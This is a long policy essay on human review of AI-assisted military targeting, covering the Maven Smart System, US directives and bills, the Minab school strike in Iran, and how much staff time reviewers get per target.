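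Their proposal would cover a program that sends drones to attack without human intervention. It would probably not cover the Maven Smart System as officials describe it, because a person approves each strike. Bondar and Mande also write that their definition would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a much broader test that a summarising tool might meet. A drafter would have to choose between the two tests. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means even before considering this kind of software, and recommends updating the definitions.

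### The President's memorandum and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current presidential policy on AI in national security, which replaced the previous administration's National Security Memorandum 25.

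The Pentagon may have issued the update, but this is unconfirmed, so the 2023 text is the latest version that people outside the department can safely rely on. A legislator should ask for the current version before debating its wording.

Trump's memorandum is in force, but it does little to define the reviewer's job. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. An officer who can switch the software off or reject a target would have some control in this sense, even without having verified anything.

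The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, and Bondar and Mande take this as support for bringing targeting software under the directive. But the accountability clause covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, and does not mention mistaken strikes abroad. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may address such strikes.

Trump did not order anyone to remove humans from targeting, though critics have sometimes overstated what he ordered. For example, Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) suggests that Kelly's amendment would override Trump's memorandum by stopping such a removal. The article's better criticism is that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out or how.

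### The bills in Congress

The executive branch can easily change a directive, which is one argument for putting the rules into law. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such policies without Congress. Laws are harder to change, which is a weakness if the rules go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later.

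Congress is acting mainly through the annual defence authorisation bill for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version, from June, would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, out of concern about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". The revision would directly address the gap around decision support systems. But Liang describes the House text as less detailed than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon, so the department would still decide what a reviewer of AI-assisted plans has to do.

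The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a longer set of rules, also in June. Its bill would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into law and require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, so it too covers more than the weapon itself. It doesn't explain what that judgment would involve.

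The most useful part for verification may be a duty to keep records of target selection data and logic. An inspector could then find out whether the officer who approved the warehouse strike had seen the nine-year-old report or only a summary of it. The "logic" requirement is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's explanation of why it wrote a sentence is also generated text and may not reflect how it arrived at the sentence. Congress would do better to ask for the inputs and outputs, which software can record: what the officer asked, which documents the search returned and what the model wrote.

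Another provision would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". These skills matter for review as well as for fighting, because analysts who no longer search the sources themselves may lose the ability to check a summary. Liang notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it was not trying to slow adoption.

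Neither committee's draft is law. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the full House had passed with the Senate version, which was still a committee draft. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December 2026, appears to be the compromise between the chambers. Anyone relying on the provisions above should first check whether it includes them.

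The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act goes further on verification. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon system. Because of the "or", approval alone would satisfy this part of the bill.

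The bill's other main requirement is stronger. For five years after enactment, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, except in missile defence. In the warehouse case, an officer's agreement with the model's suggestion would no longer be enough, and someone would have to find other evidence that the building held missile parts.

The scope of a rule on AI-generated targets depends on what counts as one. If a vision model flags a truck and an analyst then nominates the warehouse next to it, a lawyer could argue that the analyst generated the target. A site that staff listed ten years ago would fall outside the rule on most readings, even if a language model wrote the summary that moved it to the top of the list. A rule covering every target folder that contains model-written text would be easier to apply, as long as the software labels that text.

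A non-AI source may also depend on the same information as the model. The target database is a non-AI source for the entries that people wrote, but it cannot be used to check a model that has just read those entries. An analyst's report may look like human evidence but rest on detections from a vision model. As AI sorts more of the incoming intelligence, sources untouched by AI will be harder to find. The five-year limit suggests that the sponsors expect the need to fade as models improve. Better models would make fewer mistakes of their own, but they would still repeat outdated information from the records they read.

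The act remains a proposal. Axios considered the defence authorisation bill the most likely route for any limits on military AI, since Congress passes one every year.

Several senators had their own bills. One from Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, would require a human to decide "when and how" to launch autonomous weapons, Lee reports. One U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon system in nearly the same words as the directive. Bills built on that definition will leave out decision support systems unless the drafters add them.

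The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has instead suggested a rule that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop a drone that has locked onto an ambulance, but not to open an intelligence report, so the rule would do little to help someone review a target nominated in the Maven Smart System.

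### Whether final approval is enough

Defenders of current practice rely mainly on a human making the final decision. Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised that humans would always make it. Lee recounts that Trump told Time magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. Human approval is a real safeguard, because a person who must consent can also refuse, and an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to be careful. Allen, who knows the policy well, believes that the existing system protects effectively against misuse.

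Critics reply that quick approval may not amount to control. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The headline *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the concern as one of authentication, which is close to what verification means here.

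Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this kind of software is most valuable when there are many targets and little time, which is also when people are most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The group concludes that supervision turns into rubber-stamping. Its argument is mainly about a human on the loop, who has to interrupt a machine that is already acting. An officer using the Maven Smart System has to act before anything happens, which should help, but experiments on reviewers are needed to show how much.

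Politicians on both sides tend to argue about the wrong promise, which is that AI won't make the final targeting decision. In April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that she had not heard him rule out letting AI make "final targeting determinations". Hegseth could rule it out and keep his word without anyone verifying a target. Tsotniashvili similarly worries that without ways to hold people accountable, the Senate bill may preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control weakens.

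Supporters of faster targeting reasonably object that checking takes time and that delay can get people killed. If a missile launcher has just driven out of a tunnel, ten minutes spent looking for a second source may give its crew enough time to fire. Hegseth told the Senate that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles" and that the United States has to stay ahead. Bondar and Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from them. Slower forces may also have to put more of their own people in danger.

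This argument is strong for dynamic targets and for defence against incoming fire, but much weaker for buildings. The examples from Ukraine are mostly about drones that lose contact with their operators when the enemy jams the signal. That problem doesn't arise with a warehouse that has stood on the same street for 20 years, because staff can verify it before a war starts and then look only for recent changes on the day of the strike. Verifying thousands of targets is a lot of work, and a commander may want to hit many of them at once before the enemy can move what is inside. But the commander can anticipate that work and assign analysts to it in peacetime. A rule that required independent verification for deliberate targets and allowed a documented exception for urgent ones would answer most of the objection about speed.

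The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that the legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution belong to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they cannot transfer these duties to a machine or a computer program. It says AI should support human decision-makers, not replace them. The Red Cross does not oppose decision support systems as such, and its position is compatible with tools that help staff notice civilians. That position is hard to reconcile with an officer approving a target because the software proposed it, without being able to explain why the target is lawful.

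### Who is responsible for a wrong recommendation

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said the duty to use AI lawfully falls on "the human operator and the chain of command", not on the software. That must be right about the software, because a program can't be held legally accountable. But the statement doesn't specify which person is responsible for what.

Suppose the strike on the warehouse kills the staff of a food charity. The commander relied on a legal review, the lawyer relied on the target folder, and the analyst had pasted the model's summary into that folder. Someone else had decided which records the model could search, and the entry it found was years out of date. Each of them can point to another person who should have caught the mistake.

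The law gives no simple answer about the reviewer's responsibility. A mistaken attack on civilians is not automatically a war crime, because criminal liability generally depends on what the person intended or knew, although some courts also accept recklessness. Lawyers also judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what came out later. However, the state can be responsible under international law for an unlawful strike by its forces even when no individual has committed a crime.

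A persuasive but false summary could therefore make it easier for an individual officer to claim an honest mistake, but the duty of precaution limits that defence. If the officer had an hour and could easily open the original reports, relying on the summary looks like a failure to take a feasible step. More of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace if the officer had only two minutes.

Some of the responsibility may belong to the people who built the system. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions matter more to the outcome as a system becomes more autonomous. Her argument also applies, to some extent, to a system that only advises. If a developer hides the date of a database entry behind two menus, every officer who uses the system is more likely to rely on outdated information. Kevin Baker, a technology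 scholar, similarly divides the blame for a mistaken strike in Iran between those who failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Blaming developers in this way is a moral judgment, and a court would not necessarily hold them liable.

Before any strike, commanders could decide part of what the human reviewer is responsible for. Each target folder could record who verified what the site is, when, and on what evidence, separately from who approved the attack. The builder of each assistant could sign for the list of records it searches. The approving officer would then be responsible for reading those entries and for either rejecting any target without a named verifier or justifying its approval in writing.

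## Checking the intelligence behind a target: the Minab school strike

Someone has to establish what a building is before an officer can certify it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab that their target database still listed as a military site. An analyst had noticed the change about seven years earlier. People have since cited the strike both to condemn the use of AI in targeting and to argue for more of it.

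### What checking a record involves

A recommendation can't be more accurate than the information behind it, except by luck. If the target database still lists the invented warehouse as a missile store after a food charity has moved in, even a perfect summary of the entry will be false. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Maven, told the Washington Post he had warned since the project's early days that the biggest challenge was giving the model current and accurate data (the story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

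The first step in checking a record is to establish its age. An entry has at least three dates: when the satellite took the picture, when an analyst last studied it, and when someone last edited the entry. If a clerk corrected a warehouse's coordinates last month, the entry may look recent even though nobody has examined the building for ten years.

A recent picture may not be enough either. From above, a school and a barracks can both look like a long roof beside open ground. To notice a new wall between the building and a base, or a new gate onto the street, an analyst has to compare an old picture with a new one. Software can do much of this comparison.

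Open sources such as maps, business listings and websites are easy to search. The people who write them usually have no connection with the target database, so these sources can provide the independent evidence that verification requires. But listings go out of date, and an enemy could invent a clinic to protect an arms depot.

Checking a target against a second official database helps if different people compiled it from different evidence, because a copy of the first database would agree with it even where it is wrong.

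Before the war, US procedure already called for most of these checks. Each entry in the target database has an agency assigned to keep it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency for the Minab site was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Officers at Central Command must also check what other agencies send them, according to the New York Times account in the Oman Observer.

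### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The Times found that a fence was built to separate the school from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Post found that the walls dated to 2015, that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth images from 2017 showed an outdoor play area. By the time of the strike, the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

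The school was also easy to find without satellite imagery. A Reuters investigation, published in the Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and had been online for years. Albergotti reports that a scan of Iranian business listings also found it.

Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers at the base, while others came from local families. The school belonged to a network of more than 30 that served families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. These ties did not make the children lawful targets, but they may help explain why an analyst who knew of a connection between the building and the Guard saw no reason to look again.

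The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The article adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. An unnamed US official similarly told the AP that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

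The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the authoritative one, the Modernized Integrated Database described in the 2018 doctrine. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. The problem also existed outside Iran, as in Syria in the mid-2010s, where some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

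The "outdated imagery" that many reports blame can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls and entrances had been there for at least three years and the play area for about two, so the imagery should have shown most of the evidence. The written description was older than the imagery, and apparently nobody used the imagery to correct it.

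The Times notes that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Such neglect is more dangerous in a planned war, because sites that nobody has had time to check can all become targets in the same week.

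### The reviews before the strike

Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed wrong, they would have sent it for closer comparison by computer vision software. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike. Albergotti adds that a reviewer who had only outdated information and did not compare old and new pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target.

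Vetting, an optional check by outside agencies, might have brought in someone with a reason to check the intelligence. It is unclear whether Central Command requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because the campaign was so fast and large.

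In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams quotes the warning that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

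According to CNN's sources, these warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and didn't identify the building as a school. A commander who saw the same warning on hundreds of entries could have taken it for routine paperwork, and most of those entries may well have been correct. But the warnings about age were correct, and the remedy was simply to look at the sites again.

If CNN's three anonymous sources are right, the pipeline produced a usable warning before the Minab strike, and people with the authority to act on it decided not to. The failure would then involve more than information sitting in the wrong tool. Central Command did not answer The New Arab's request for comment.

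### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab started telephoning parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45. Several witnesses put it later, between about 11:15 and 11:30. One of them, a father, told the Post that he had arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door. The children were still leaving when the missiles hit. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

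Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, says at least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Others count three missiles, and the AP could not establish the number. Satellite images showed signs of at least seven explosions along a roughly 325-metre line that included the school. The missiles were probably accurate and destroyed the building that someone had entered as a target.

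The death counts vary, partly because so many of the bodies were hard to identify.

- **Iranian state media** reported around 150 dead by the next day and soon afterwards 168, according to the AP. The Post's story of 11 March cites them for at least 175. CNN attributes to the same media a still higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults, which may come from treating the total as a count of children.
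- **Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva** said that 150 students had died, as Reuters (2026) reported in March.
- **NPR** counted at least 165 civilians in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
- **The prosecutor of Minab County** lowered the official total from 168 to 156 in April after an investigation. His count consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.
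- **Airwars** has identified 157 of the dead by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. It gives 168 as the upper limit.

The last two counts are the most reliable because they come from identifying individuals, and they nearly agree. The school had separate floors for boys and girls, though it is often described as a girls' school. Of the 120 pupils the prosecutor counted, 73 were boys.

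### Competing accounts of the cause

The United States hasn't published its own explanation. The public accounts come from anonymous officials, and their emphasis changed between March and September.

On 11 March the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a military inquiry. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, in which the "target coding" labelled the school as a military target. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials told the Times this was unlikely and the cause was probably ordinary human error. They did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

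The Post's sources that day were less certain about what the planners thought they were hitting. One said that staff had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew that a nearby arms depot was on the target list, but couldn't say whether the missile had gone astray or the intelligence was wrong. Later reports support the second explanation.

A week later, Albergotti went further than the officials, concluding from his interviews that humans, not AI, were to blame because they had missed the changes in the imagery or failed to record them. This fits what is known about the database. But his sources were former officials and people who knew only some aspects of the campaign, and he wrote months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings.

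In September Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises it as a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some analysts had identified the changes at the site, but the information didn't get into the main database. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that the officials also blamed staffing cuts, and mentions the reduced civilian-protection office. Erfan's headline overstates the case, because the Pentagon has published no such finding and the officials named AI as one cause among several.

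"Human error" and "overreliance on AI" can describe the same mistake. An officer who assumes that a target is sound because it appears in the Maven Smart System with coordinates and a priority has made a human error by relying on software. The choice of words still matters for preventing another such strike. If the cause was one careless analyst, the remedy is training or discipline, but training the remaining analysts won't do much if commanders used fast software as a substitute for analysts who would have rechecked the sites.

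The summaries of Bloomberg's report don't make clear what "reliance" meant. Staff may have taken the system's display as a sign that someone had checked the record. The software may also have moved targets along too fast for anyone to check, or removed a step in which someone used to open the file. An inspector would need to know which of these happened, because each has a different remedy.

No public evidence shows that a language model caused the error. The building's military label was already wrong by 2019, about five years before Claude was added to the Maven Smart System. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which conflicts with the Times account of Claude's role. Even if the claim were true, it would not show that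 the school was among them.

Claude could still have played some part. It might have summarised the target folder and repeated the military label, which would have made the label look better supported than it was. It is also unclear whether the school was among the hundreds of locations that staff added just before the war. The log of requests to the model and the edit history of the target folder would settle both questions, but neither is public.

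Palantir can reasonably say that it didn't write the database entry and had no power to correct it. That answers the charge that its software invented the target, but it is a weaker defense of the software's design, because whoever designs a targeting screen decides whether a user can click past a warning about an old entry. The military shares responsibility for that design, since it sets the requirements. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, as saying that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

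### The unpublished inquiry

Central Command's first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally go through all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that this stage had not begun by early July, which his sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources disputed that.

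The general who led the investigation submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official told Cohen that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required further examination. This is plausible given the history of the database. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews, even though it was still striking Iran. The staff choosing the next targets needed to know how this one had gone wrong, even if there was a case for withholding the findings from the public.

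In March, lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target, Military Times reported. In July, they demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Cooper has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in the summer that he didn't think the United States was responsible. He later said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports.

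The legal criticism doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The dates support that argument. The target was a fixed building, and planning for a war with Iran had gone on for decades, so it is hard to see why checking the target again was not feasible. In September, UN-backed experts cited possible US war crimes in the strikes on Iran, according to a headline in Chennamkulath's article. The word "possible" matters because criminal liability depends heavily on what individuals knew. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings could become evidence of that knowledge.

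### Would better use of AI have found the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can, and a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search might have been enough to catch it. In the Los Angeles Times, some targeting experts propose that software automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

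They are probably right about detection. Image-comparison software is built to notice changes like the walls, gates and sports field. A language model with access to open web material could have found the school's website, provided it could match the school's name to the coordinates. This would also have been a real check on the DIA's entry, because the website didn't derive from it.

The workload of such a check looks manageable for deliberate targets. Suppose it runs on 2,000 buildings and flags one in ten, and an analyst needs an hour to resolve each flag. The 200 hours of work would take 25 analysts one eight-hour day. These numbers are invented, and a real check might flag many more sites, but a planned war usually allows more than a day of preparation.

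An analyst had already found the school in 2019, as the proposed software would have done, but the finding went into a tool that targeters didn't use. A better detector connected to the same tool would have made no difference. Another alert wouldn't have helped either if commanders were prepared to bypass it, as they reportedly did with existing alerts. AI would have prevented the strike only if its finding had reached the target folder and someone had been required to resolve it before approval.

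Much also depends on what the military asks the software to do. Nobody has reported that staff used the Maven Smart System before the war to search systematically for reasons to remove sites from the target list as well as reasons to add them. Lewis told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

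Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the use of Maven in the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, though the increase may have other causes. The early Maven tools analysed drone video and contained no language model, so their record is weak evidence of what a system built to look for schools could achieve.

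People have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce "has been spread thin". This history counts against blaming Minab on AI. It is equally a reason to doubt that AI will solve the problem, because neither the poorly maintained database nor the planners' assumption that someone else had checked the site was a failure of detection.

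### What changed after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises them, based on Bloomberg's reporting in September. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source material to show civilian activity near targets. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

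These changes address real weaknesses. The main problem with optional vetting is that someone must first suspect a particular building, and re-examining the record automatically removes that requirement. Open-source material gives reviewers evidence from outside the target database. In a case like Minab, with new walls and a website, the revised system would have a good chance of flagging the problem.

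It can't correct the authoritative database. If the Maven Smart System flags the warehouse as a probable food charity, the official entry will still list it as a missile store until someone changes it. Another command or program that reads the entry may then repeat the original mistake. Much the same thing happened in 2019, when a correct observation stayed in one tool while the database remained wrong. The remedy is to connect the tools, finish the replacement database, and give a named person a deadline for accepting or rejecting each proposed correction. Most of this work doesn't involve AI.

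The new flags also need more authority than the old warnings had. The Yeshiva World describes flags that help analysts and notes that the system does not remove targets by itself. It doesn't mention any rule that a flag must stop a strike. A stronger arrangement would keep a flagged deliberate target off the approved list until someone had recorded new evidence about it, and would require any commander who overrode the flag to sign a written reason. Commanders could still override a flag quickly in an emergency, but an inspector could see how often they did.

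The software may also fail to flag a civilian site. Many clinics and shelters have no website, and a family can move into a barracks without building a wall, so the software may find nothing unusual about these places. Busy reviewers may then take the absence of a flag as confirmation that the target is military, when it means only that the software found no contradiction in the material it had.

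The error rates of the new checks are not public, nor is the number of targets that commanders have dropped because of them. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that stale intelligence could cause another deadly mistake. An inspector could sample the flags raised since the changes, count how many led to a corrected entry in the authoritative database, and record how long each correction took.

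## Working out how much time each review gets

Comparing satellite pictures, asking another agency about its database entry and resolving one of the Maven Smart System's new flags all take staff time. The Pentagon has said a lot about how fast it now finds and strikes targets, but not how long people spent checking each target in Iran. Most of its figures describe throughput, the number of targets processed or struck in a given time, and others give the delay between finding a target and striking it.

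A force can shorten that delay without checking any less. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day in its early years, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. On a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one, or spend 33 times as long on each target. Commanders decide how to use the saved time, and published figures suggest that much of it went to handling more targets.

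### What the published figures count

The best-known figure is for the first day of the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Al-Monitor, 2026). This is a count of strikes, and the targets were not all separate sites. According to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, a target could be a single launcher or radar array. One careful review of an air base might therefore cover a dozen targets.

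CSIS describes the first-day total as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but Katrina Manson told Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". More than 100 aircraft attacked in one wave that day, along with ships and ground launchers, and a force that size can hit many targets from a list drawn up by hand.

The pace then dropped sharply. Central Command (CENTCOM) counted just over 1,250 targets after two days, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at about 6,000 after 13 days, and a later edition put it at more than 11,000 after 29 days. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 after 38 days. These rounded totals imply roughly 460 targets a day in the first 13 days, 310 a day in the next 16 and 220 a day in the last nine, with an average of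 about 340 a day over the whole period.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the same total in testimony to a House subcommittee in May. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) credits the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform with enabling the strikes and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also writes that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. He doesn't explain which steps now take seconds. A search across 179 data feeds might take seconds, but neither statement shows that a legal review does.

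Representative Sara Jacobs pressed Stanley at the hearing on human judgment and civilian harm. He answered that humans and AI both make mistakes by themselves and that the aim is "better decisions faster", according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. He referred her to the policy staff for the rest and gave no figure for how long a person spends on a target.

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) gives her figures as daily totals, reporting that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The tenfold gain implies a rate of about 100 a day before computer vision.

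"Processed" might mean that software put a candidate target on the screen, or that staff took it all the way to approval. US forces never reported striking close to 5,000 targets in a day, so the number is best read as a claim about capacity. It also rests on estimates, and neither CSIS nor GZERO Media explains how anyone measured the gain.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

One claim about staffing comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. According to the Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in a headquarters basement and now runs three times a year. Soldiers practise finding targets, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They start with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

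*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which drew on more than 2,000 staff. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the head of the geospatial agency later claimed the team could "match and even exceed" the older cell.

This ratio compares numbers of people, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the claim that units cut the time needed to target accurately "by a factor of 100". She doesn't report that. She also doesn't publish an error count, although the organisers of an exercise know what each practice target really is and could have kept one. The comparison of staff numbers may also be uneven, because the 20 people don't include the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped develop the system.

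Even a much smaller saving would still be valuable, and the methods spread beyond the exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* recounts that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, took elements of Maven with him when he went on to lead Central Command.

Army leaders also hoped that firing units could reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Probasco does not report that anyone met this goal. If a single 20-person cell made all of these decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That could be enough to dismiss an obvious mistake, such as a bus that the software has labelled a launcher, but it seems too short to establish who uses a building.

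### What the rates would mean for reviewers

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each review would get that long only if one person checked all the targets, one at a time, during those 24 hours without a break. With more reviewers, the average staff time available for each target is the total staff time divided by the number of targets.

If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 working hours, or about 42 twelve-hour shifts. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock requires 20 people on twelve-hour shifts and provides 240 working hours a day, which is 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The table applies the same staffing to the other published rates.

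| Targets per day | Where the rate comes from | One target every | Staff time per target with ten on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Implied rate before computer vision | 14.4 minutes | 144 minutes |
| 340 | Average over 38 days in Iran | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | First day in Iran | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | Claimed capacity with language models | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

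The staff of ten is invented, because the real number of reviewers is not public. The times in the last column are totals for everyone who looks at the target. If an analyst, a collateral damage estimator and a lawyer share 14.4 minutes, they average less than five minutes each. Adding analysts doesn't give more time per target to the commander, who may have to approve every target personally. A commander who approved 1,000 targets one by one in a ten-hour day would have 36 seconds for each, which is one reason commanders approve lists.

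### Reviews carried out before the war

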